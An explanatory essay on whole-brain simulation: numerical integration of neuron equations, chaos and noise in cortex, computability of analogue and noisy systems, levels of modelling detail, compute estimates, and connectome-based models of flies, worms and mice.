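C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across a patch of membrane, C is how much charge it takes to change that voltage, and I is the current coming in from elsewhere. The other three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the conductance when every channel of that kind is open, and each E is the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and track how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, such as

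dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m,

where α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close.

These quantities all change continuously, but a digital computer updates them in steps. Suppose that a patch on its way to a spike is at −40 millivolts, with m = 0.3, h = 0.5, n = 0.4 and no current coming in. With commonly used values for the constants, the sodium current raises the voltage at 145.8 millivolts per millisecond, while the potassium current and the leak lower it at 34.1 and 4.3. The net rise is 107.4 millivolts per millisecond. Over a step of 0.01 milliseconds, the voltage rises by about 1.07 millivolts, to −38.93. At −40 millivolts, α and β for m are both about 1 per millisecond, so m rises by 0.004, to 0.304. The computer updates h and n in the same way and repeats the calculation from the new values. The sodium current now raises the voltage at about 149.4 millivolts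 per millisecond, and this self-sustaining rise produces the spike.

The method treats each rate as constant during a step, although the rate changes. A simpler equation shows how much this matters. In the earlier example of people passing decimal notes, a patch of membrane starts 10 millivolts above its resting voltage, and the gap shrinks at a rate of one tenth of its current size per millisecond. After 10 milliseconds, the exact gap is 10/e, or about 3.679 millivolts.

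| Length of step | Calculated gap (mV) | Error (mV) | Error with the midpoint method (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 3.487 | 0.19 | 0.0066 |
| 0.1 ms | 3.660 | 0.018 | 0.00006 |
| 0.01 ms | 3.677 | 0.0018 | 0.0000006 |

With the simple method, making the steps ten times shorter makes the error about ten times smaller. The midpoint method estimates the rate halfway through each step and uses it for the whole step, and the same reduction in step length makes its error about a hundred times smaller. If the steps are longer than 20 milliseconds, each step of the simple method overshoots the resting voltage by more than the gap that existed before the step, so the simulated voltage swings more and more widely.

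### Two runs that drift apart

In the leaking patch, mistakes fade. If you start the voltage 0.1 millivolts too high, it will be less than 0.04 millivolts too high after 10 milliseconds. In a chaotic system mistakes grow, and an initial error e becomes roughly

e × exp(kt)

after a time t, until it is as large as the system allows. The constant k, the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth.

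Even a simple system can be chaotic. One example takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. Starting from 0.300 gives 0.448 after eight steps, while starting from 0.301 gives 0.719. The gap doubles at each step on average, so k is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

An error e grows to about the size of the quantity itself after a time of ln(1/e)/k. An ordinary computer keeps about 16 digits, so its rounding errors are about 10^−16 and take about 37/k to grow that large. If a random event in a brain changes a voltage by a thousandth of its range, that difference takes only about 7/k. If k were 20 per second, these times would be about 1.8 seconds and 0.35 seconds. So if a chaotic brain could be rewound and run again with slightly different molecular noise, it would diverge from its first run about five times sooner than rounding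 would make a simulation diverge from the exact solution of its equations.

A simulation's time steps usually contribute more numerical error than rounding does. But even a step error of 10^−8 takes about 18/k to grow to order one, still much longer than 7/k. Each further digit of precision delays the separation by only 2.3/k. No simulation could match a particular chaotic brain for long, but this limit isn't specific to digital machines, because a second brain in almost exactly the same state would also diverge.

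The comparison assumes the simulation has the right equations. If one of its rules is wrong by 1%, the simulation diverges from the brain after a time of about 4.6/k, sooner than the noise in the example would make the brain diverge from its rerun. Unlike noise, which varies in direction, a wrong rule also keeps pushing the simulation the same way.

### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated what a single extra spike does in a living brain. In anaesthetised rats, they injected tiny pulses of current, shaped like the input from a synapse, into 40 pyramidal neurons in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then measured how much a pulse raised the chance of a spike within 5 milliseconds. The increase was too small to see in any one trial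 but was clear over many.

The chance of an extra spike rose by 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. Published recordings from connected neurons suggested that an input from one neighbour delivers about 0.31 picocoulombs, and a computer model of the cell suggested that where the charge arrives on the cell makes little difference. One input therefore causes an extra spike about 1.9% of the time (0.061 × 0.31). A neuron in this region contacts roughly 1,500 others, so one extra spike directly causes about 28 more among them on average (1,500 × 0.019). Unchecked, this growth would produce about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. But the extra excitatory and inhibitory spikes start to cancel out, and the disturbance levels off.

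The figure of 28 is a product of several estimates, with a margin of 13 either way. But a disturbance grows as long as each extra spike causes more than one other, so even 15 would be enough. London and colleagues also checked the result more directly. They made a single neuron spike and recorded from the surrounding tissue with a 16-site probe, repeating this about 13,000 times over ten neurons. Their estimate implied that the average firing rate nearby should rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. In the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, it rose by 0.03 to 0.065.

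They calculated from the rate of growth that a neuron's voltage varies randomly by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts between runs with identical outside input. The voltage has to jump by about twice that amount very quickly for a spike to occur reliably at a precise moment. In their recordings, jumps fast enough to fix a spike to within a millisecond happened about once every three hours in each neuron. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on average firing rates across many neurons, because these averages remain stable under disturbances that change the exact pattern of spikes. They acknowledged that fast jumps might be more common in awake animals, and that their analysis assumed that inputs simply add up.

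A strong signal from outside can keep different runs from diverging. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the same region in mice that were actively touching things with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes in these periods often varied as little as a whole-number count with the same average can. If a neuron fires 0.6 times per touch on average, random (Poisson) firing would give a variance of 0.6, while always firing either once or not at all gives the minimum, 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. London and colleagues had allowed for cases like this, and restricted their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and to processing further from the senses.

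Small disturbances in the cortex can also affect what an animal does. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of a single cortical neuron. The neuron fired a rapid burst of spikes rather than just one.

### Errors that vanish and errors that spread

In some models of the cortex, not every small error grows, although the formula e × exp(kt) suggests that it does. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, simulated networks of simple model neurons that inhibit one another and fire irregularly. When they removed a single spike, the overall firing rate hardly changed, and one extra spike elsewhere soon made up for the loss. Yet the detailed spike pattern diverged from the original at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of connections per neuron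 times the firing rate. With 1,000 connections and ten spikes per second, that rate is 9,000 per second, which multiplies a difference by a thousand in less than a millisecond.

In the same networks, a small enough disturbance died out. Monteforte and Wolf picture each possible history as running through a narrow tube. A disturbance that stays within the tube fades, and one that leaves it puts the network on a different course. The probability that a disturbance of size ε causes a separation is

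1 − exp(−ε/ε_ft),

where ε_ft is the typical radius of a tube. A disturbance of that size causes a separation about 63% of the time, and one a thousandth of that size about 0.1% of the time. In such a network, most rounding errors would disappear without effect. But the failure of one synapse to pass on one signal is sometimes enough to cause a separation, and real synapses fail constantly. Larger networks have narrower tubes, though, so a simulation of a whole brain would have less room for error than these models suggest.

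The result depends on how the model neurons spike. Those in *Reservoirs of Stability* fire the instant they reach a threshold. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) had used neurons that accelerate gradually into a spike. Those networks were chaotic in the ordinary sense, so even the tiniest errors grew. They lost about one bit of information about their earlier state with each spike. A spike in the sensory cortex carries roughly that much information, so a detailed pattern of spikes couldn't preserve a memory of a stimulus for long.

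Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, connected the two cases with a model in which they could adjust how sharply a spike starts. Making spikes sharper strengthened the chaos up to a point and then weakened it. A neuron is most sensitive during the upswing to a spike, and a sharper upswing leaves less time for an input to arrive. With sharp enough spikes, the networks had long, nearly stable periods with short bursts of intense chaos, and Engelken and colleagues think that cortical neurons are tuned to work this way. If so, 7/k and 37/k are only averages, and two runs of a brain might stay close for a while and then separate abruptly.

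Engelken and colleagues also found that these changes had almost no effect on how often or how irregularly the neurons fired. Someone who tested a simulated brain by comparing only those two statistics could therefore be badly wrong about how it responds to small disturbances.

### Histories that learning makes different

Godfrey-Smith replies to the argument from noise that a neuron's activity keeps changing the neuron, so small differences will "accumulate and compound". He also points out that a brain would change over the years even if no one replaced its neurons. To judge a replacement, we therefore have to compare the brain's whole history with the replacement to its whole history without it.

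He is right that learning can turn a passing accident into a lasting difference. Suppose an animal visits one of two feeding places each day, and each visit makes it more likely to return to the same place. On the first day, it is equally likely to go left or right. After it has gone left on L of n days, it goes left the next day with probability (L + 1)/(n + 2). An animal that happens to go left on the first day therefore goes left on the second with probability 2/3, and after three lefts in a row the probability is 4/5. Two identical animals could easily develop opposite habits because of one random event on the first day.

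A simulation that chose left or right at random each day with equal probability would match the average over many animals, with half the visits on any given day to the left, but it would get the frequencies of whole histories wrong. The probability that the learning animal goes left on all of the first ten days is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, while in the simulation it is 1/1,024. If the simulation also included how each visit changes the next choice, it would get both the average and the frequencies of whole histories right.

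Because of noise, the same brain could have had many different histories. A simulation therefore has to match the distribution of possible histories, including how the brain changes with use and how it responds to events along the way. This is a stricter requirement than giving a plausible answer on each occasion. It also resolves much of Godfrey-Smith's objection, because differences caused by noise accumulate in the original brain too.

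Small errors that always go the same way can give a simulation the wrong distribution of possible histories. If a simulation strengthens its synapses by 1% too much every day, and nothing corrects this, they will be about 2.7 times too strong after 100 days, and the distribution will get worse over time. The brain's own stabilising processes might limit the damage if the simulation includes them. Godfrey-Smith's objection is strongest for errors like this, which may be too small to find in any single operation. They would also be hard to find by watching the person, because each brain has only one history and nobody can rerun it to see how often it would have gone differently.

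### Whether a computer can calculate the distribution

For some systems without noise, a computer can calculate each step but not the long-run behaviour. Mathematicians describe long-run behaviour using *invariant measures*, which are distributions over a system's possible states that stay the same as the system moves on. They can show what share of its time the system spends in each region. *Dynamics and abstract computability* (2009) states that there is a system whose steps a computer can calculate but which has no invariant measure that a computer can calculate.

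Noise removes this difficulty. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) showed that if a small random disturbance affects each step, then for almost every size of disturbance a computer can calculate all of the system's invariant measures that don't split into simpler ones. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) explains that the noise makes these measures clearly separate from one another. According to *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015), Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise leaves only one invariant measure. If the system's rule is also easy enough to work with, the time needed to calculate the measure grows only as a power of the number of digits required.

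The theorems assume, roughly, that the system's states stay within bounds and that its rule never changes. A brain's voltages and concentrations stay within bounds, and a changing synapse needn't break the second condition if we count its strength as part of the brain's state. But brains receive new input, grow old and die, so they never settle into a long-run distribution, and the theorems don't prove that we can calculate the distribution of a person's possible lives. They do show that noise can make a system's statistics easier to calculate, even though it makes any particular history impossible to predict. A computer can also estimate the distribution over a limited period by running a simulation many times with different random numbers.

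### A wave that no computer can calculate

A more ambitious objection is that no computer can compute everything brains do. Campero and colleagues mention a theorem that people use to support this objection. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that a three-dimensional wave can start in a shape that a computer can calculate as precisely as you like and later have a shape that no computer can calculate that precisely. The wave equation is standard and deterministic, so the result seems to show that nature can do something a computer can't.

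Pour-El and Richards's example works because a wave in three dimensions can focus, and its later height at a point depends on the slopes in the starting shape as well as the heights. Knowing the heights very accurately doesn't tell you the slopes, because a ripple a millionth of a millimetre high that repeats every millionth of a millimetre is as steep as one a metre high that repeats every metre. Their starting shape has heights a computer can calculate but slopes it can't. The later wave is computable if a computer can calculate the slopes as well, or if we measure how close two waves are by their energy instead of their height at each point.

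Neurons don't appear to meet the theorem's conditions. Voltage spreads along a dendrite more like heat along a metal bar than like sound through a room, so fine ripples fade instead of focusing. Noise would also swamp the infinitely fine detail the construction needs. Even a wave that met the conditions wouldn't be a useful computer, because someone would have to prepare its starting shape exactly and measure the result exactly. Campero and colleagues say analogue computers can compute some of these solutions, but a physical process that follows an equation doesn't automatically give anyone access to the unlimited digits of the solution.

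### Networks with exact weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks that are more like a brain, made of simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a value between 0 and 1. They proved that if the weights are fractions, such as 3/7, the networks can compute exactly what a digital computer with unlimited memory can, and that if the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can also solve some problems that no digital computer can.

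The extra power comes from the digits of the weights, which already contain the answers, much as Chalmers's voltage encodes the answers to the halting problem. The network reads the answers off instead of working them out. Suppose a weight is 0.1011… in binary. The network doubles it, and the first digit is 1 if the result is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. The network then subtracts 1 if the digit was 1, and repeats the process to get the next digit.

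The theorem assumes that the weights are exact and never change, that every operation is noise-free, and that at least one weight is a number no computer could calculate. Real synapses are noisy and keep changing, and storing a thousand digits in a single synapse would take over two hundred times the minimum of 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated. The critic would also have to explain how an uncomputable number got into the synapse and how it came to encode anything useful.

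In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen studied analogue machines, including networks of spiking neurons, whose quantities stay within a fixed range and which are subject to some noise at every step. They showed that if such a machine has to give the right answer with a probability safely above one half, even a tiny amount of noise reduces it to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of distinct states. A finite automaton can tell whether a message of any length contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to remember "even" or "odd", but it can't tell whether the message contains as many 0s as 1s, because the difference between the two counts could be larger than any number it can store.

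In outline, a limited range contains only so many states that can be told apart despite the noise, so it doesn't matter whether the machine's weights are uncomputable.

Neurons fit these assumptions fairly well, because their voltages stay within a range of roughly one or two tenths of a volt and random events affect them all the time. The theorem also requires shared time steps, which neurons don't have, though we could describe a brain's state once every hundredth of a millisecond. A pencil and plenty of paper give a person more memory than the brain alone has, just as extra disks give a computer more memory. The theorem doesn't specify how large the automaton would have to be, and even a thousand units with two states each have 2^1,000 possible combinations.

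### Analogue machines without noise

Even without noise, there is reason to doubt that analogue machines can outdo digital ones. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised version of the differential analyser, the kind of machine that Turing later used in his reply to the argument from continuity. Shannon's "general purpose analog computer" contains units that add, multiply and integrate continuous quantities without error. For example, if one unit integrates y to produce z, and another integrates −z to produce y, their outputs trace out a sine and a cosine.

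For a long time this machine seemed weaker than a digital computer, because it couldn't produce some functions that digital computers can calculate, such as the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. *Computing with Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) attributes this to Shannon's requirement that the machine work in real time, meaning that its output at time t had to be the answer for t. A digital computer instead takes an input and produces better and better approximations to the answer. Olivier Bournez and his colleagues proved in 2007 that if we let Shannon's machine do the same, then on a bounded interval it can compute exactly the functions that a digital computer can calculate to any desired precision.

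The two kinds of machine are also comparable in speed. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) measures the time an analogue computation takes by the length of the curve that its changing quantities trace out. Running the machine faster doesn't shorten the curve, so it doesn't make the computation count as more efficient. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) states the resulting theorem that these analogue machines can compute, with comparable efficiency, exactly the functions that a digital computer can calculate in a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits required.

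These theorems apply to machines with finitely many quantities that obey equations built from sums and products, with constants that a computer can calculate. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations also contain exponentials, but an extra variable can often turn these into sums and products. Diffusing chemicals and electric fields vary from point to point, so a model has to divide the space into finitely many small regions. The theorems don't cover random vesicle release. Neurons are therefore not strictly machines of this kind, but the theorems still show that continuity and perfect accuracy aren't enough to take a machine beyond what digital computers can do. Shannon's machines have both and would need something more, such as an uncomputable constant.

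### Coupling to a chaotic world

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith instead base their argument on chaos. As Campero and colleagues summarise their view, consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between the brain, the body and the environment, whereas engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos. A computer can at best approximate the equations that describe such a system.

A computer whose circuits suppress chaos can still calculate chaotic behaviour. The rule that turned 0.300 and 0.301 into 0.448 and 0.719 runs on any laptop, and weather forecasters use computers to simulate a chaotic atmosphere every day. They can't predict the weather on a particular afternoon next year, but the storms in their models form and move much as real ones do.

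Landgrebe and Smith could reply that an approximate history might not resemble any real one. For some chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that a calculated history stays close to a true history with a slightly different starting point, but nobody has proved this for a realistic model of a brain. A modeller would have to compare the statistics of the simulation with those of real tissue, and nothing in the argument shows that they must differ.

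The environment makes prediction harder, because any gust of wind or passing voice can change what a brain does next. Predicting your life would mean simulating those too. But a machine wouldn't need to predict anyone's life to have a mind. With sensors and a body, it could interact with the same unpredictable world you do, and its chaotic responses would affect what it encountered next.

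## How much detail a brain simulation needs

How much detail a brain simulation needs depends on what it is for. Suppose engineers simulate the brain of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. They might want each simulated neuron to fire when the real one would, or they might only want large groups of neurons to have the right average activity. They might want the simulated animal to behave like a rat, to remember this particular rat's lever, or even to taste the food. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

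Experimenters can test a model of a single neuron directly, by injecting the same current into the cell and the model and comparing the spikes. Models of group activity are harder to test because recordings are incomplete. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recordings so far, which cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the neurons in *C. elegans*. These recordings often capture only 1 to 30 images a second, so a neuron can fire several times between images. One of the most advanced tests, ZAPBench, gives a model 10 seconds of a zebrafish's recorded activity, sampled once a second, and scores its predictions for the next 30 seconds across more than 70,000 neurons. Because the sampling is so slow, a model could score well while getting the individual spikes wrong.

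Behaviour is easier to record. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal would pass if it coped with new surroundings, threats and tasks as a living one does. To test for memories, experimenters would need to check for something that only one individual has learned, such as where the rat's lever is, but they have no separate test for experience.

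A model can also pass a test for the wrong reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A model that reproduced the causal processes in the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing. They call the first model a simulation and the second an emulation, though many people use the words interchangeably.

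### From wiring to molecules

The distinction comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report based on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It lists eleven levels at which one might model a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. The table shows the levels in between, with the report's estimates of how many arithmetic operations per second simulating a human brain would take at each.

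| Level | What the model keeps track of | What it adds about graded and chemical signals | Operations per second (2008 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | Which regions connect to which | Nothing about individual neurons | None given |
| Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | Graded rates, but no spikes | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | Synapses that strengthen, weaken and tire | 10^18 |
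| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in many compartments of each neuron | Graded voltages in dendrites and axons | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also transmitters and other small molecules | Chemical concentrations | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | Slow changes in how a cell responds | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes | Also the states and positions of protein complexes | The machinery inside each synapse | 10^27 to 10^30 |
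| Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | Chance events such as one molecule binding | 10^43 |

The note-passing model belongs at the level of the spiking network or slightly above it. Someone who objects that neurons also use graded voltages is therefore asking for a model at the level of electrophysiology, and someone who objects that they use diffusing chemicals is asking for the next level of detail. Electric fields don't have their own level, but a model that already tracks currents can include them.

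Simulating the brain in finer detail is worthwhile only if the finer details affect what happens at the coarser level. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for a level at which finer details stop having this effect. You can predict a laser's behaviour without following each atom, but you can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because they keep changing the large ones. A synapse might offer a scale separation. Whether a vesicle releases its transmitter depends on a few calcium ions, but the next cell is affected only by whether and when the release happens, so a model that gets the probability of release right can ignore the individual ions.

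Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a suitable level of detail exists between atoms and whole brains, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if it didn't. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought that a level between the spiking network and the metabolome would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two suspected that the first emulations might have to include protein complexes. The poll shows what a small group of interested experts expected in 2007, but it isn't evidence that they were right.

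The report also rates how likely an emulation is to need diffusing chemicals ("somewhat likely"), electric fields and glia (both "possible"), and analogue computation ("very unlikely"). These ratings are consistent, because a digital computer can calculate graded signals without being analogue. The rating for electric fields relied on evidence that they matter only in a few places, such as the olfactory system. It came three years before the experiment in which weak fields shifted spike timing in slices of rat cortex, so the case for including fields is somewhat stronger now.

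The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, said in MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the report didn't amount to a roadmap. He said it concentrated on how to scan the brain's structure and did not explicitly address "system identification", which means working out the rules that an unknown system follows. Without those rules, even a perfect scan would show the brain's components but not what each one does. Koene considered system identification fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs.

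### Three estimates of three different things

The 2008 report forecast when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level of detail. For a spiking network the forecast was 2019 or 2042, depending on whether the report extrapolated from supercomputers or ordinary computers, and for electrophysiology it was 2033 or 2068. Supercomputers have since passed 10^18 operations per second, although Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of one at about $600 million. But nobody could use such a machine to emulate a particular person, because no human brain's wiring has been fully mapped. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

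Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives much lower figures. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that, more likely than not, 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gave a probability of under 10% that more than 10^21 are required. He described his figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations and warned that neuroscientists don't agree on the matter.

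Carlsmith's 10^15 is ten million times smaller than the 2008 figure for electrophysiology, but the two don't conflict. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to reproduce the brain's mechanisms, whereas Carlsmith estimated what it would take to do what people can do, so he could leave out any mechanism that had a substitute needing less computation. Someone who thinks that experience depends on graded voltages can't use Carlsmith's estimate as a guide, because a machine could do everything people can do without having graded voltages.

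Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and work out two examples. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and its synapses weaken with use and then recover. They find that one modern graphics processor could run a worm's or a fly's brain in real time, a mouse's would take a small cluster, and a human's would take a very large one.

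Even the more detailed example leaves out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses, so it couldn't form new long-term memories. It also falls short of the same report's definition of a "minimal brain emulation", which would need an accurate wiring diagram, neurons divided into compartments, several interacting neuromodulator systems, connections that grow and disappear, and time steps of microseconds or less. So the 2025 estimates cover the computing resources needed to run the models that researchers commonly build, and an emulation may need much more.

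Memory can limit a brain simulation more than computing speed does. By the 2025 estimates, simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations per second, which a single advanced processor can manage. But it also takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and that processor has only 288 gigabytes. Storing the brain's state alone would therefore take four to seven processors, which would have to keep exchanging data.

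### Imitating one neuron

A more detailed model doesn't always imitate a neuron better. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of neuron models, which lists how many operations each model needs to simulate a neuron for one millisecond and how many features of real spiking it can produce. The simplest threshold model needs 5 operations and produces three of the features. The Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1,200 and produces 19, while Izhikevich's own model needs 13 and produces 21.

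The comparison considers only current arriving at the cell body and ignores the dendrites, where most inputs arrive, so the saving of about 99% in computation may involve some loss of accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues add that Izhikevich's model can behave differently when the time step changes, and that running it accurately may take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how much the dendrites matter in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They began with a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from the cortex and recorded which patterns of input made it fire, to the nearest millisecond. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output. In these networks, each layer of simple units combines the outputs of the layer before. A network needed five to eight layers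 to imitate the simulated neuron well.

The main reason was a type of receptor channel called NMDA, which passes more current when the voltage around it is already raised. Two inputs that would each raise the voltage by 5 millivolts on their own might add up to 10 millivolts at the cell body if they arrive on separate branches. On the same branch, each strengthens the other, and the total might be 16. A model that treats the neuron as a single point has no branches, so it gives the same result in both cases. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

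The result is good evidence that graded interactions within a dendrite affect when a cell fires, which suggests that the spiking network is too coarse a level of description to match single neurons. It also shows that a digital system can reproduce those interactions. But the neuron was itself a simulation, so the test provides no evidence about anything that simulation left out, such as peptides or gene activity.

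The number of layers isn't a fixed measure of the neuron's complexity either. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same data with fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers, where the earlier networks had used millions. In their model's units, the effect of past inputs fades slowly, as it does in a real membrane. A simulation can apparently leave out a great deal if what remains resembles the neuron in the relevant respects.

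### Flies built from their wiring

A crude model of each neuron might be good enough for a whole circuit. Philip Shiu and colleagues tested this in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They used the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain to connect more than 125,000 simple threshold neurons, all with the same electrical properties. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

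Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons caused activity to spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons would take part. Experimenters then used light to activate or silence neurons in living flies, and the flies' responses largely matched the predictions. The model did well on antennal grooming too.

This is an impressive result for a model that has no gap junctions, no peptides and no neurons that signal without spikes. But extending the mouthparts in response to sugar is a short, reliable reaction, so it should depend mostly on which neurons are connected. A hungry fly and a well-fed fly can have nearly the same wiring, yet the hungry one responds more readily to sugar. The model cannot represent hunger, so it predicts the same response for both. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peptides help regulate feeding,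 aggression and sleep in flies, and a model without them would probably do much worse on such behaviour.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used graded units to model 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring diagram didn't show how quickly each type responds or how strong each synapse is, so they estimated those values by training the model to detect motion in films. The model's predictions about individual cell types agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

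Both models are digital, and the second calculates graded voltages without difficulty. It initially lacked information about the cells, which the researchers made up for by training it on the task the circuit performs. That works for detecting motion, but nobody could write down the task a whole human brain performs and train a model on it.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

The same wiring diagram can produce different activity, because it doesn't show how responsive the neurons are. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each time activity goes round the loop it returns at 90% of its previous strength. A steady input of 1 then builds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. If the neurons are slightly less responsive, so that activity returns at 80%, the total halves to 5.

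Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in large networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They treated one artificial network as the real brain and trained a second to reproduce its activity. Both had the same connections, but the second began with the wrong properties for its individual neurons. Knowing the connections often did little to determine the activity. The second network could learn to match the neurons it was trained on and still get the others wrong, but recording from a small subset of neurons was often enough to remove the ambiguity.

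That is encouraging, since nobody can record from every neuron in a large brain. But the task is easier when both networks follow the same kind of equations. If a real brain also uses peptides and the model has none, training may produce settings that compensate for the missing peptides in the recorded conditions but fail when the animal becomes hungry or tired.

Anatomy can provide some of the missing properties. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that some synapses are "silent" because they lack a common type of receptor, and that these look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. A scan would have to detect the receptors to tell them apart.

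### Worms that crawl and very large mice

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of the worm with a virtual body now reproduce basic behaviours. In a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target as real worms do. But a different simulation, which Randi and colleagues built from the wiring diagram, predicted the signals between neurons less accurately than guessing the same value every time. These results are compatible because many patterns of activity can make a flexible body crawl, so a model can reproduce the crawling with the wrong signals.

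A computer could instead learn the worm's dynamics from recordings, with few assumptions about biology. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a highly predictive model of this kind would need almost ten times as many recordings as currently exist, even though the worm has only 302 neurons.

Simulations of mammalian brains have become very large. In late 2025, a Japanese and American team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Researchers have also used 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. However, the largest piece of mouse brain that has been densely mapped is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The rest of the wiring in such models has to come from statistical rules, so the models could not contain any particular mouse's memories. Zanichelli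 and colleagues therefore describe the human-scale simulations as tests of feasibility.

Commercial interests are another reason for some caution. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, discloses in it that he holds equity in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation. Experiments on living flies support the fly model's predictions. A company's video of a virtual animal walking would be much weaker evidence, because an animator or a conventional controller could produce similar movements.

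### Updating a synapse only when something happens

The amount of computation a brain simulation needs depends partly on how often the computer has to update each part. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a detailed simulation typically takes 10,000 steps per second. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so updating every synapse at every step would require 10^18 to 10^19 updates per second. If each synapse receives about one spike per second and the computer updates it only when a spike arrives, the total is 10^14 to 10^15 updates per second, or 10,000 times fewer.

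A computer can skip the time steps between spikes because a synapse changes predictably while nothing arrives. Suppose that each spike uses up 40% of a synapse's available transmitter, and that the shortage shrinks with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. If the synapse was full before a spike and no other spike arrives, the shortage one second later is 0.4 × e^(−1000/500), or about 5%. This single calculation gives the same result as 10,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The current that each spike causes in the next cell also fades predictably, and the computer can add the currents from many similar synapses into one running total.

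Updating synapses only at spikes reduces their computation about 10,000-fold, but it reduces the whole simulation's by much less because the neurons' voltages still change all the time. With five compartments per neuron and 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, as in Izhikevich's comparison, 86 billion neurons need about 5 × 10^17 operations per second. If each synaptic update takes ten operations, the synapses need another 10^19 to 10^20 operations per second with constant updates, but only 10^15 to 10^16 with updates at spikes. The total therefore falls by a factor of roughly 20 to 200. This fits the reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues expect from the method, though they warn that few current programs support it well and that the advantage shrinks in networks that fire a lot.

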